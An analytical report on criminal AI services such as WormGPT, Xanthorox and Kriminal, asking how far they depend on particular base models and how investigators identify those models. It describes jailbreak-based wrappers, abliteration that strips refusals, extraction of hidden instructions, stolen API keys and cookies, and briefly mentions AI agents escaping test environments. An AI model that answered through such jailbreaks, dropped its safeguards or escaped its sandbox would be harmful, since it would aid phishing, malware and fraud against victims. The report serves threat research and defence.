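# How much criminal AI tools depend on which base model is available

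## What a criminal AI tool is made of, and what it means to depend on a model

WormGPT was a chatbot that a Portuguese programmer sold on HackForums, an English-language hacking forum, in the summer of 2023. It was one of the first widely known criminal AI tools, which are programs that use an AI model for phishing, fraud, malware, intrusion or sexual images made without the subject's consent. Mainstream chatbots such as ChatGPT refused many such requests, and WormGPT's selling point was that it did not. Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, dates its announcement to March 2023, its release to June and its closure to 8 August. A subscription cost €60 to €100 a month, and a private installation cost about €5,000.

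The programmer told Krebs on Security (2023) that the service had used GPT-J since its launch. The research group EleutherAI had put GPT-J online in 2021 for anyone to download. It has 6 billion parameters, the numbers set during training that determine what a model produces. By the programmer's account, GPT-J was WormGPT's base model, the general-purpose model, trained by someone else, from which the tool was made.

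WormGPT's roughly 200 paying customers might not have been much worse off if EleutherAI had never released its base model. In the same interview, WormGPT's maker said it had "no difference from any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks". He was trying to present the service as harmless, so he had a reason to play it down, but the market partly supports his claim. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found 14 such services for sale on underground markets and forums in 2023. WolfGPT and XXXGPT appeared in July and Evil-GPT in August, and all three ran on models from OpenAI. It is harder to know how well they worked compared with WormGPT, because the researchers paid for WormGPT but never received access.

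### The parts of a tool

*В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes a study by the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University, whose analysts obtained the leaked source code of one "hacking AI". Its backend model, the model that produces the tool's answers, was an openly available one from the French company Mistral. The service gave the model public articles on cybersecurity to draw on. It also used hidden instructions, which the operator adds to every conversation and the customer never sees, to direct the model to play the part of an AI without restrictions. The advertisements also promised automatic port scanning and viruses that rewrite themselves, but neither feature existed.

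The remaining layers are commercial. Customers need an interface, usually a website or a bot on the messaging service Telegram, and a way to pay, usually in cryptocurrency. About 200 of the more than 4,000 people who had registered with the leaked service had bought access. Kommersant reports prices of $60 to $700 for such products, while CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026), which draws on the same research, puts ordinary subscriptions at $20 to $50 a month.

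Some tools have another layer, a fine-tune, between the base model and the hidden instructions. A fine-tune is a version of the base model that someone has trained further on chosen data, such as malware code or conversations that contain no refusals. The backend model is the fine-tune if the tool has one, and otherwise the base model itself.

An operator can replace any of these layers without changing the others. The name is the easiest to keep. Simonovich examined two later products called WormGPT, advertised in October 2024 and February 2025, and found one running on Mistral's Mixtral and the other on xAI's Grok. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes most "GPT" brands in this market as disposable marketing shells. A brand's survival for three years therefore doesn't show that any one model mattered for that long.

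### Ways to build one

The cheapest method is a wrapper, which adds an interface and hidden instructions to an existing model without retraining it. The underlying model is often hosted, meaning that it runs on its provider's computers and users reach it through an account or an API (a connection for other software). Providers train these models to refuse criminal requests, so the hidden instructions usually include a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to answer anyway. BlackhatGPT, sold for $199 a month in 2023, came with demonstration videos that seemed to show a new criminal model. TrendAI's *Back to the Hype* reports that researchers at the security company Trend Micro followed the address visible in one video and found an interface that sent a jailbreak to OpenAI's API. Customers of such services pay for anonymity and a jailbreak that the seller keeps up to date.

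Hosted models are risky for criminals because the provider can cut off access. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho point out that if malware queries a hosted model while it runs, its AI functions stop once the provider notices and revokes the access key.

Stolen accounts reduce that weakness. Members of a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected customers' login credentials that were exposed online, used them to enter AI services, altered what the services would produce and resold the access. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools, providers, who adapted and supplied them, and users, who made sexual images of celebrities and other forbidden material. The victim pays for the usage, and the AI company eventually blocks the victim's account. The buyer still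 needs the hosted model to remain available and a steady supply of new accounts.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and then run or alter them without the provider's involvement, and nobody can recall the copies. Running a model takes hardware. According to Cisco Talos, the threat-research arm of the network company Cisco, larger models generally give better results but need more of it. An operator may not have to alter the model at all. Mistral-7B-v0.1, with more than 19 million downloads, came without any moderation mechanism, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the *Malla* researchers.

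When an open-weight model has safeguards, someone else has usually removed them already. An unrestricted model, which sellers tend to call "uncensored", is an open-weight model that rarely refuses because someone took its safeguards out or never put any in. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 of them on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Their makers had fine-tuned existing models on harmful data or on data stripped of refusals, merged several models into one, or used abliteration. Abliteration relies on the finding that refusals correspond to a particular direction in a model's internal activity. It alters the parameters so that the model can no longer represent that direction, and it requires no retraining. Most of the people who make these models are not known to have any part in crime, but criminals can pick a finished model and use it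 as a backend.

Of the methods criminals actually use, fine-tuning a model themselves takes the most work. WormGPT's maker claimed to have done this. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, he advertised training data full of malware. Training a whole model from scratch would take even more work and is prohibitively expensive. Ciancaglini and Sancho found no genuinely homegrown model running on criminals' own infrastructure at the end of 2025, and they think the reason is economic, since legitimate companies have already spent the billions required.

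"Criminal fine-tune" is often only a sales label that justifies a price, and buyers can rarely check it. The sellers of WormGPT 4, a 2025 product at $50 a month, would not say publicly whether they had fine-tuned a model. Specialists also disagree about what some tools are. Unit 42 counts KawaiiGPT, a free tool from the same year, among models built for malicious purposes, though it leaves open whether the maker's claim of a custom model is true. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe KawaiiGPT as a wrapper on commercial models including DeepSeek and Gemini. Sometimes there is no model at all. When Cisco Talos tried to buy FraudGPT, the seller supplied a login that did not work and then asked for cryptocurrency to fix it. None of this has put buyers off, and in September 2026 *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reported another subscription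 service, Luciferus, which the security company Sophos had found on a hacking forum.

### Dependence as a counterfactual

Knowing which model a tool runs on does not by itself show how much the tool's customers depend on that model. On 4 January 2024 OpenAI retired two old models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, and three of the services in the *Malla* study, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, stopped working. In one sense, these services had depended completely on those models. But a customer of Evil-GPT could have switched to FreedomGPT, which ran on an unrestricted version of Meta's Llama 2 and was still operating in March.

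*Malla* tested both services in 2023, and its figures give a rough idea of what a user would have lost by moving from Evil-GPT to FreedomGPT. When asked for malicious code, Evil-GPT returned compilable code 57% of the time and FreedomGPT 21%. When asked for phishing emails, they returned readable ones 93% and 87% of the time. By these measures, a user who wanted malware would have lost a good deal and one who wanted emails very little. The measures cover only whether code compiles and text reads smoothly, not whether a crime would have succeeded.

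Dependence, then, is a comparison between two situations. It is the value to the criminal of the best model available, minus the value of the best one left if the model in question is removed, with cost and effort already subtracted on both sides. In symbols, let *A* be everything the criminal can get hold of, let *R* be whatever is removed, and let *V* be the net value of the best remaining option, where working without any model always counts as an option:

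Dependence on *R* = *V*(*A*) − *V*(*A* without *R*)

*V* should include cost and effort because criminals take them into account. Trend Micro's researchers observed in 2024 that criminals adopt a new technology only when it returns more than their existing methods, and that they factor in the risk of arrest. They may prefer a slightly weaker model that runs without an account to a stronger one that logs every request.

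Two related terms are common in this literature. Uplift is how much more a criminal can do with a model than with none. Marginal uplift is how much more the criminal can do with one model than with the best alternative still available. Dependence on a single model is its marginal uplift after subtracting costs, and it is lower when substitution, or switching to another model when one becomes unavailable, is easier.

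Take an invented phishing crew whose tool runs entirely on Model A. The crew has these options, in dollars a month:

| Option | Takings | Costs, including effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, open-weight, now in use | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
| Model B, an open-weight rival | 9,700 | 600 | 9,100 |
| Model N, the newest, hosted | 10,400 | 1,500 | 8,900 |
| No model, a hired writer instead | 8,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

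Every word the tool produces comes from Model A. If Model A became unavailable, the crew would switch to Model B and lose $400 a month, about 4% of its net income. An investigator who took the tool apart would correctly report that it runs wholly on Model A, but a reader might wrongly conclude that removing Model A would put the crew out of business.

In the example, removing Model B alone costs the crew nothing, because the crew does not use it. Removing A and B together costs $600, more than the $400 total for removing each separately, because each model can replace the other. Criminals can therefore depend heavily on a group of models even if they depend little on each model in it. Evidence that losing one model barely affected criminals does not show that losing ten would barely affect them.

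### Some model, one model or the newest model

The claim that crime "depends on AI models" can mean three different things, and each corresponds to removing something different from the table.

Crime may depend on having some capable model. We can measure this dependence by what criminals would lose if every model were removed. The phishing crew would go back to its hired writer and lose $3,500 a month, more than a third of its income. Nobody could remove every model now, because open-weight models are on so many private machines, but the figure is an upper limit on what any narrower restriction could cost the crew.

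Crime may depend on one particular model, as people supposed WormGPT depended on GPT-J. If that model becomes unavailable, the size of the loss depends on how well another model can replace it. For the crew, the loss was $400. This loss is what matters when a provider retires a model or bans a group of accounts, or when a sharing site takes down an unrestricted model.

Crime may instead depend on the newest model. The phishing crew does not depend on it. Model N writes somewhat better emails, but the accounts keep getting blocked, and the crew would lose nothing if the developer had never released the model. An intrusion crew might depend on it heavily. Suppose the crew earns $20,000 a month after costs by using Model N to find ways into company networks, and could earn at most $4,000 any other way. It then depends on the newest model for $16,000 a month, until something else can do the same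 work. How long that takes depends largely on the capability lag, which is the time an open-weight model takes to match the ability of a closed model, whose developer keeps the parameters private. Withholding a model may therefore delay some crime even where it can't prevent it permanently.

Most of the evidence comes from threat-intelligence reports, which are accounts of criminal activity that security companies, AI developers and public agencies publish. These reports are strongest on what a tool contained and what its users did with it. Dependence is the difference between what those users did and what they could have done with the next-best model, but the reports seldom test the latter.

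## How investigators identify the model behind a criminal tool

To learn which model a tool uses, an investigator normally needs a copy of the tool or a working account, but sellers do not always provide one. For *Malla*, Lin and colleagues collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023. They filtered the listings with GPT-4, checked the results by hand, and found only 25 that advertised a criminal AI service. These covered 14 different services.

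The researchers obtained nine of the 14 tools. They bought seven and got the other two as free samples from sellers. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT but never received access. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when the researchers asked how well it worked, and refused to sell it.

The table gives the backend model of each service and the researchers' evidence for it.

| Service | Backend model | Evidence |
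|---|---|---|
| WolfGPT | OpenAI Davinci-002 | Source code |
| Evil-GPT | OpenAI Davinci-003 | Source code |
| XXXGPT | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Page of the website hosting it |
| BadGPT | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Network traffic |
| EscapeGPT | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Label in network traffic; analysis of answers |
| DarkGPT | OpenAI Davinci-003 | Its own chat page; analysis of answers |
| FreedomGPT | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Download link; analysis of answers |
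| CodeGPT, MakerGPT | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | The product was a jailbreak |
| WormGPT, FraudGPT, BlackhatGPT, DarkBERT, DarkBARD | Not established | No sample |

Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored is an unrestricted version of Meta's Llama 2. CodeGPT and MakerGPT were jailbreaks sold without a service, and Lin and colleagues listed the results for both under GPT-3.5 in their conference slides.

The study also covered 198 public projects, which were chatbots anyone could use on Poe and FlowGPT. People use these two websites to build chatbots on top of existing models. Of the 198 projects, 174 ran on GPT-3.5, 14 on Anthropic's Claude-instant, six on GPT-4, two on Claude-2 and two on Pygmalion-13B, an open-weight fine-tune of Meta's Llama. The services and projects together used eight backend models.

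The project attributions are fairly reliable because they came from the website that supplied the model. But they are weak evidence of which models criminals prefer, since the tools' makers could choose only from the models the two websites offered.

### Source code

Source code is the strongest evidence because it contains the instruction that sends a customer's question to a model. Researchers had the source code for Evil-GPT and WolfGPT, so they could see which OpenAI model each tool called.

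Code can also reveal things that a customer would struggle to find out. In December 2026, Positive Technologies and ITMO University described a leaked "hacking AI" whose code showed an ordinary Mistral model behind the persona and none of the advertised extra features. Kommersant reports that the product essentially just retold public material. Roughly 5% of its registered users had paid for it.

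The finding comes from *ИИ и кибербезопасность 2027* ("AI and Cybersecurity 2027"), the first in a planned annual series. On its investor blog, Positive Technologies says that about 50 authors spent several months on the study. There, the company identifies the backend only as an open Mistral model. Mistral has released open-weight models of very different sizes, so this does not show how capable the service was. The analysts had the code of only one service, and others on sale may be built differently.

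Even complete code may mention models that the tool does not use. ThreatDown, a security company, examined a subscription service called Kriminal and found xAI's Grok in its code. The code also listed Anthropic's Claude for work on long texts, according to SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, but did not show how the operator had obtained access to Claude. The researchers confirmed Grok by questioning the tool, but could not confirm Claude that way. The operator may have been using Claude, or may only have planned to.

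Some tools use several models at once. SC Media describes Nytheon AI as a collection of altered open-weight models from Google, Meta, Reka AI and Alibaba, with different models handling different kinds of work. Nytheon AI also sent speech and scanned text to hosted services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, so naming any one model as its backend would be misleading.

### Network traffic

When a tool runs on a website, investigators can record what their own browser sends and receives. Lin and colleagues identified BadGPT's backend this way. Trend Micro traced BlackhatGPT to OpenAI from an address visible in the tool's demonstration video.

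Traffic is weaker evidence than code because investigators can usually see what the browser sends to the seller's server but not what the server sends to the model, so they have to rely on labels in the browser's traffic. EscapeGPT's traffic contained one label naming "gpt-3.5-turbo" and another naming a jailbreak. Those labels probably described what the server did next, but they could have been wrong, because a programmer can leave an old label in place after changing models or copy one from someone else's software.

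### Statistical attribution

The researchers had clues about which models DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT were built on, but no conclusive evidence. So they trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to recognise a model from its answers.

The researchers chose six candidate models: three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 and two Davinci models), GPT-J, Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. They sent each model 20 requests for malicious code at each of 21 settings of "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are, and ran every combination six times. Six of the 15,120 queries failed, leaving 15,114 responses. The researchers converted the prose and code in each response into lists of numbers, and trained a neural network to predict which model had produced it.

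They tested the network by cross-validation, training it on four-fifths of the responses, having it classify the remaining fifth, and repeating this until it had classified every fifth. When the network named a model, it was right 87% of the time (precision), and it recognised 87% of the responses that a given model had produced (recall). Guessing at random among six models would be right about 17% of the time.

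Identifying the model behind a real criminal service was harder than this test. The test responses came from the same requests and the same six models as the training responses. The researchers also sent their requests directly to the models, whereas a criminal service adds hidden instructions that may change how the answers read.

The bigger problem is that the classifier picks the best fit among six candidate models, even if the true backend is a seventh. It might well have labeled a service running on GPT-4 as GPT-3.5, a similar model from the same developer. Collecting more answers would not necessarily expose the mistake, because the similarity could produce the same wrong label every time.

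The study's data suggest that the model behind a criminal tool could easily be missing from the classifier's candidates. Of the 198 public projects, 22 ran on GPT-4 or one of the two Claude models, which were not candidates. If criminal services had used these models at the same rate, about 11%, the classifier could have attributed at most 0.89 × 0.87, or 77%, of responses correctly. The researchers chose as candidates the models that appeared most often in tools they had already identified, which made a less familiar backend hard to discover. A classifier that can return "none of these" reduces the risk but leaves more cases unresolved.

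The three results have some outside support. The classifier assigned DarkGPT to Davinci-003, the model named on DarkGPT's chat page, and DarkGPT stopped working after OpenAI retired that model. It assigned FreedomGPT to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. FreedomGPT's stated model was Liberty, whose download link led to Luna. It assigned EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5, which matched the traffic label. However, the conference slides mark the direct clues for all three services as "only evidence".

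### Questioning the tool and reading its advertising

Investigators can also ask a tool which model it runs on. When ThreatDown's researchers asked Kriminal to drop its persona, it named Grok, reproduced its hidden instructions in full, and named the company that supplied its web searches. The code had already pointed to both suppliers, so in this case the answers were correct.

Without the code, the model's answers about its identity would have been much weaker evidence. Such answers come from a model's training and its hidden instructions, and an operator can write a false name into those instructions. Models trained on text from ChatGPT sometimes call themselves ChatGPT. Careful investigators therefore hedge their claims. Cato Networks, Simonovich's employer, wrote that the WormGPT sold in February 2025 "appears to be a wrapper on top of Grok", as quoted in The Record's *Researchers say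 cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*.

Tools are more reliable when they repeat their hidden instructions. Lin and colleagues first tested this on 143 public projects whose instructions were already visible, so they could check the results. They succeeded 93% of the time, usually recovering wording close to the original. They then recovered the instructions of 54 of the 55 projects that concealed them. Such instructions can show that a tool relies on a jailbreak, but they don't always reveal which model the jailbreak targets.

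Advertising is the weakest evidence, because sellers profit from claims that buyers cannot check. Kriminal's operator described it as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API", but ThreatDown found almost exactly that. MessiahGPT's operator says its model was built from scratch on hacking manuals and dark-web archives, but Paubox's *Criminal AI services now sell phishing tools for 8* treats this claim as unconfirmed. By claiming to own the model, a seller can suggest that no AI company can switch the product off.

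Other sellers have the opposite incentive and advertise a well-known model's name. Help Net Security's *DIG AI* reports that the seller of DIG AI, a dark-web assistant, announced that it ran on "ChatGPT Turbo". OpenAI has offered both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, so even if the claim is true, it doesn't identify the model. Sophos' *AI in the underground* cautions that many claims about AI on criminal forums are unvalidated.

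### Two doubtful cases: EscapeGPT and WormGPT

*Malla* reports that EscapeGPT runs on GPT-3.5, but *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a later paper also led by Lin, reports that it runs on GPT-J. This matters because OpenAI could have cut off a service that used GPT-3.5, whereas nobody can withdraw GPT-J from people who have already downloaded it.

EscapeGPT more likely used GPT-3.5 than GPT-J. The traffic label and the classifier's result both support this, and the classifier could have chosen GPT-J, which was among its six candidates. The researchers also extracted part of EscapeGPT's hidden instructions, which closely resembled a publicly shared jailbreak. GPT-J never had the safety training that a jailbreak is meant to defeat, so an operator using it would have had little need for one. The seller's forum listing called the product a "jailbreak gpt". In *Malla*'s tests, EscapeGPT's malicious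 code compiled more often than any other service's, which would be surprising if it ran on GPT-J, a small model from 2021.

Part of the confusion may come from *Malla* itself. Its overview table lists EscapeGPT under "uncensored LLM", the paper's term for an unrestricted model, although the paper later classes GPT-3.5 as censored. In the slides, the same column is headed "claimed infrastructure", which suggests that the entry repeats the seller's description. The operator may also have changed models at some point. EscapeGPT's website had closed by March 2024, so nobody can repeat the test.

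There is less evidence about which model is behind WormGPT. The researchers had GPT-J in their classifier, but they had no answers from WormGPT to compare with it. The slides list an "uncensored LLM" as WormGPT's claimed infrastructure. The claim that WormGPT was built on GPT-J therefore rests on press reports and on what its maker told Krebs on Security.

The maker's claim is plausible because GPT-J was free to download without an account, and a seller who wanted to impress customers could have named a more powerful model. But *Malla* shows how easily such a claim can be repeated as fact. Its price comparison describes WormGPT as using a fine-tuned model, although the researchers had never been able to use the service.

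It isn't clear what all of WormGPT's customers received. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments, worth $28,325 in total, made to its cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Other buyers complained on forums that they had paid and received nothing. By Simonovich's dating, the service closed on 8 August, so the last payments arrived about a month later. Its shop page was still online in June 2024. Some customers may have paid for a service that no longer existed, in which case there was no model behind their purchase.

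### What threat-intelligence reports miss

Most attributions become public through threat-intelligence reports, and the organisations that write them see different parts of the market. An AI developer can connect an account with a crime because it holds the account's conversations, but it cannot see conversations with a rival's model. If it bans a criminal, its records of that person end with the ban. If abuse of its service then falls, the developer cannot tell from its own data whether criminals gave up or switched to another model, which anyone measuring dependence needs to know.

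Leaked records avoid some of this problem because they can cover several companies' products. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes how Cisco Talos studied prompt histories and other material that hackers had accidentally exposed online. These hackers relied mostly on closed models. But the prompt histories came from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so they could reveal little about hackers who used other software. They also left out more careful hackers, who had not exposed their records.

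A criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves much less evidence, because no provider keeps a log and no seller advertises the tool. Investigators can rarely identify the model from the finished product either. Analysts first thought the VoidLink malware was the work of a coordinated team because it was so well made. They learned that AI had helped write it only because its operator made a security mistake, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026).

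Lin and colleagues also tried to trace crimes back to the services they studied in *Malla*. They searched for the malicious code the services had written for them in VirusTotal, which keeps reports on files that people submit for malware checks. They also compared the services' phishing emails and pages with 71 real emails and 36,343 real pages, counting any pair with a similarity score above 0.9 as a possible match. They found no matches. The highest scores were 0.64 for emails and 0.84 for pages.

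Criminals may still have been using the services. The VirusTotal search could find only exact copies of a file, and a model asked twice for the same program will often write it differently. The researchers also had few prompts and few real emails to work with. Their experiment mainly shows how hard it is to trace a crime back to a model.

Where researchers look also affects which models they find. On Poe and FlowGPT, nearly all the criminal projects used hosted models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin et al.) instead searched seven directories of AI tools, and 52 of the 188 web applications it examined used unrestricted models. Neither figure estimates how much crime involves each type of model.

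Security companies also have a commercial interest, because they sell protection against the threats they describe. Positive Technologies reported the leak in a blog post for investors that also explained why it was adding support for AI agents across its products, so it had a reason to make AI attacks look serious. The leak is more convincing because it went against that interest and made a supposed hacking AI look rather ordinary. The same study's count of 55 AI attack cases calls for more caution. Five involved autonomous or nearly autonomous models, but Kommersant notes that these included legal searches for vulnerabilities and tests in which AI agents escaped their test environment, as well as criminal operations.

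Forum discussions provide a partial check on the developers' evidence that criminals value hosted models, because they include people who avoid hosted services and whom the developers cannot observe. Check Point Research found from such discussions that the use of self-hosted models was growing but still limited. Users complained that local models performed worse, and commercial models remained more productive even for people with openly malicious aims. These findings support the developers' evidence. But a criminal whose private model works well has little reason to discuss it on a forum, so criminal use of open-weight models is probably more common than these reports suggest.

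## Tools that run on hosted commercial models

Most of the criminal AI services that researchers have taken apart send customers' questions to a hosted model. Ciancaglini and Sancho concluded in January 2026 that reselling jailbroken access to commercial models was still the dominant business in this market. AI companies can cut these services off, so studying them is the best way to see what criminals do when they lose access.

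### How a reseller turns access into a product

A seller needs an API key, the string of characters an AI company uses to identify which account to bill. The key can come from the seller's own account or belong to somebody else. The seller's server uses it to send each customer's question to the AI company with the hidden instructions, then passes the answer back. The customer pays the seller a subscription, and the account's owner pays the AI company for the usage.

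Of these services, outsiders know most about how Kriminal works. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the website's code listed its suppliers, each with a link to the billing page where the operators could add credit. This suggests that the operators paid xAI, Grok's developer, for access rather than stealing it. They added the same hidden instructions to every request. They sold Grok as "NEXUS" at 10 cents a message and Claude as "CIPHER" at 15 cents. Monthly plans ran from $12.99 for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800.

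The operators mostly added branding, a cryptocurrency checkout and the instructions. ThreatDown calls Kriminal one of the most popular tools in the criminal market, but on its website the operators claimed only about 18,400 messages from 2,300 active users, an average of eight each. Sellers have an incentive to inflate such numbers. If these are roughly right, most users hardly used the service after trying it.

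### The documented cases

The evidence is strongest for Xanthorox, because the company that owned the underlying model checked its own records. The seller advertised a custom model on private servers that used nothing from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* (Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo) reports that the chatbot revealed its hidden instructions without resistance when asked. Much of the text was a jailbreak, which the owner of a custom model would not need. The chatbot also said it ran on Google's Gemini Pro.

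Google investigated and confirmed that Xanthorox had been accessing its models. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that the service ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini. Sancho and colleagues also inferred the exact version, Gemini Pro 1.0, but this is much less certain because they relied on the chatbot's own output about how much text it could handle at once.

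There is less evidence about which model runs keanu-WormGPT, named after the forum user who advertised it. Simonovich relied on the chatbot's statement that it was Grok and on its leaked hidden instructions to bypass Grok's safeguards. A few days after the first leak, the chatbot revealed a different set to the researchers, although the seller had tried to prevent this. Simonovich cites no confirmation from xAI. Kriminal's link to xAI is firmer because it appears in the website's code. The version is also uncertain for Kriminal, since the code listed variants of Grok 3 but the chatbot called itself Grok 4.

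Unit 42 did not establish which models KawaiiGPT runs on. Ciancaglini and Sancho name DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2 but do not explain how they know. The developers of DeepSeek and Kimi-K2 publish their models' parameters, so a ban by one hosting company would not make those models unavailable, but only Google can supply Gemini.

The backends of two recent services, MessiahGPT and Luciferus, are unknown. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* reports that MessiahGPT is advertised as a model with 128 parts, called "experts", of which only 16 work on any one piece of text. Trellix could not verify this, and the description would fit a renamed model as well as a new one, because several well-known open-weight models have similar designs. Markovic reports that Sophos suspects, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. If so, it probably does not run on a hosted commercial model.

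| Tool | Advertised or found | Price | Seller's claim | Likely backend | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xanthorox | October 2024 | $300 a month | Own model on own servers | Gemini and other commercial models | Strong for Gemini: Google confirmed it |
| keanu-WormGPT | February 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Grok | Moderate: chatbot's answers and hidden instructions |
| KawaiiGPT | July 2025 | Free | Custom-built model | DeepSeek, Gemini, Kimi-K2 | Moderate: one research team, method not explained |
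| Kriminal | Reported August 2026 | $12.99 to $99 a month | Own uncensored model | Grok; Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 for some tasks; possibly Claude | Strong for Grok: website code |
| MessiahGPT | 2026 | From $8 a month | Trained from scratch | Unknown | Seller's claims only |
| Luciferus | August 2026 | $35 to $75 a month on the forum, $22 to $47 on its website | Own model with 120 billion parameters | Unknown, possibly Qwen | Weak: low-confidence assessment |

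The prices of these tools have little to do with the model. Xanthorox charged $300 a month for a service that used Gemini, while KawaiiGPT, which apparently also used Gemini, was free. Xanthorox's customers were paying for the jailbreak and for privacy, which nobody could check, rather than for a better product than Google's. Sancho and colleagues found that Xanthorox wrote good malicious code but had no working internet access and knew nothing about reasonably recent security flaws.

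### Where the access comes from

Some sellers pay for their access, as Kriminal's operators seem to have done, while others buy stolen access. According to Trellix, one buyer on the Exploit forum runs an automated service that buys Claude session cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in to an account. Anyone with the cookie can use the account without its password. The buyer pays 50 cents to $2 for an account on the cheapest paid plan and $5 to $35 for one on the most expensive, depending on how much of the usage allowance is left.

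These are wholesale prices, and the end user presumably pays more. Illicit access can still be cheaper than legitimate access. Trellix also found a relay service that passes requests on to the underlying models and offers access at 65% below official prices. Its operator promised not to add any filters, apparently because other resellers do.

Sophos found similar offers, including one seller's offer of API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Another seller advertised access to several models. Both sellers were new to the forums but quickly attracted interest.

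Poorly secured servers are another source of keys. People in countries that block foreign AI services often use open-source programs called One API and New API, which manage access to many models in one place. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers regularly break into these installations, some of which still have their default passwords, and collect the stored keys, which then go on sale.

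Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that stolen access to AI models, which the industry calls "LLMjacking", has cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says a business can run up a $100,000 bill in minutes. Bills this large are more likely to come from resale to many customers, or from automated tools that may send thousands of requests, than from one person typing questions into a chatbot. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such automated tool, which the security company Bitsight found on criminal forums.

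Offenders can use free trials to access commercial models without a victim's account. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes offenders who register accounts automatically, use up the free allowance on one and then switch to another. They also use intermediary software that hides who is making the requests.

With this much supply, the cost of replacing an account may matter more to a reseller than which company made the model. Suppose a reseller has 100 subscribers who each pay $50 a month, needs one account at a time, and pays $35 for each replacement. If the AI company takes a week to find and close an account, replacements cost about $150 a month, or 3% of the reseller's income. If it takes a day, they cost about $1,050, or 21%. If it takes two hours, they cost about $12,600 and the reseller loses money.

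All of these figures except the $35 are invented, but they show how an AI company could hurt a reseller without improving its model's refusals. It could detect abuse faster, or it could make accounts more expensive to replace by checking identities, limiting free trials and helping customers protect their keys. Raising the official price would do less, because people who use stolen keys don't pay it.

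Customers still care which model they get. Kriminal charged five cents (50%) more per message for Claude than for Grok, and the cookie buyer on Exploit specifically wanted Claude accounts. Five cents is a small difference for anyone who needs a few phishing emails, but the choice of model could matter much more to skilled intruders who need the strongest one they can get.

### The Davinci retirement

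WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working on 4 January 2024, when OpenAI retired the Davinci models they ran on. This is the clearest natural experiment on what happens when criminal tools lose their model. OpenAI withdrew the models from all customers at once, so a new account or stolen API key could not restore access. It was replacing old products, not pursuing criminals, and had announced the date in July 2023. Evil-GPT went on sale that August, using a model already scheduled for retirement.

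Until March 2024, Lin and colleagues followed all nine services they had obtained. The six that did not use Davinci models form a small comparison group. Two of them, BadGPT and EscapeGPT, also disappeared, because their websites shut down, while CodeGPT, MakerGPT, XXXGPT and FreedomGPT remained available. Nine services are too few for a statistical test, and the two other closures show that such products often fail for unrelated reasons. But the Davinci services almost certainly failed because their models were withdrawn, since a program cannot get output from a model that no longer exists.

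The three products therefore depended on particular models, but mainly because their sellers didn't switch to another one. OpenAI still offered GPT-3.5, which all the other services except FreedomGPT already used. Switching to it would have taken a small code change and probably a jailbreak, and jailbreaks for GPT-3.5 were easy to find.

Pricing may explain why the sellers didn't repair their products. Evil-GPT cost $10 and WolfGPT $150, both as one-time purchases, so repairs would have earned the sellers nothing more from existing customers. DarkGPT's seller had more reason to make repairs, since customers paid 78 cents for every 50 messages, but at that price the service may never have earned enough to justify the work.

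Some copies of Evil-GPT and WolfGPT may also have kept working. The researchers had received both tools as source code, and their own copies stopped working. But a seller could have sent other customers an update, or a customer who could program could have switched the code to GPT-3.5, and the researchers might not have known. DarkGPT is a clearer case because customers used it through the seller's own service, so its failure affected all of them.

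It is much harder to say whether the customers lost anything, because Lin and colleagues did not measure how much phishing or malware those people produced before and after 4 January, or even whether rival services gained customers that month. According to their price list, a DarkGPT customer who switched to FreedomGPT would have paid 10 cents a message instead of about 1.6 cents. At those prices, 20 phishing emails would have cost $2 instead of about 30 cents.

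Heavier users could have paid $90 a month for XXXGPT or bought CodeGPT or MakerGPT, the two jailbreaks for GPT-3.5, for 10 of the forum's own tokens. Most customers could probably have found a replacement within a day, but it is unknown whether they did. Some may have needed the tool so little that they never replaced it.

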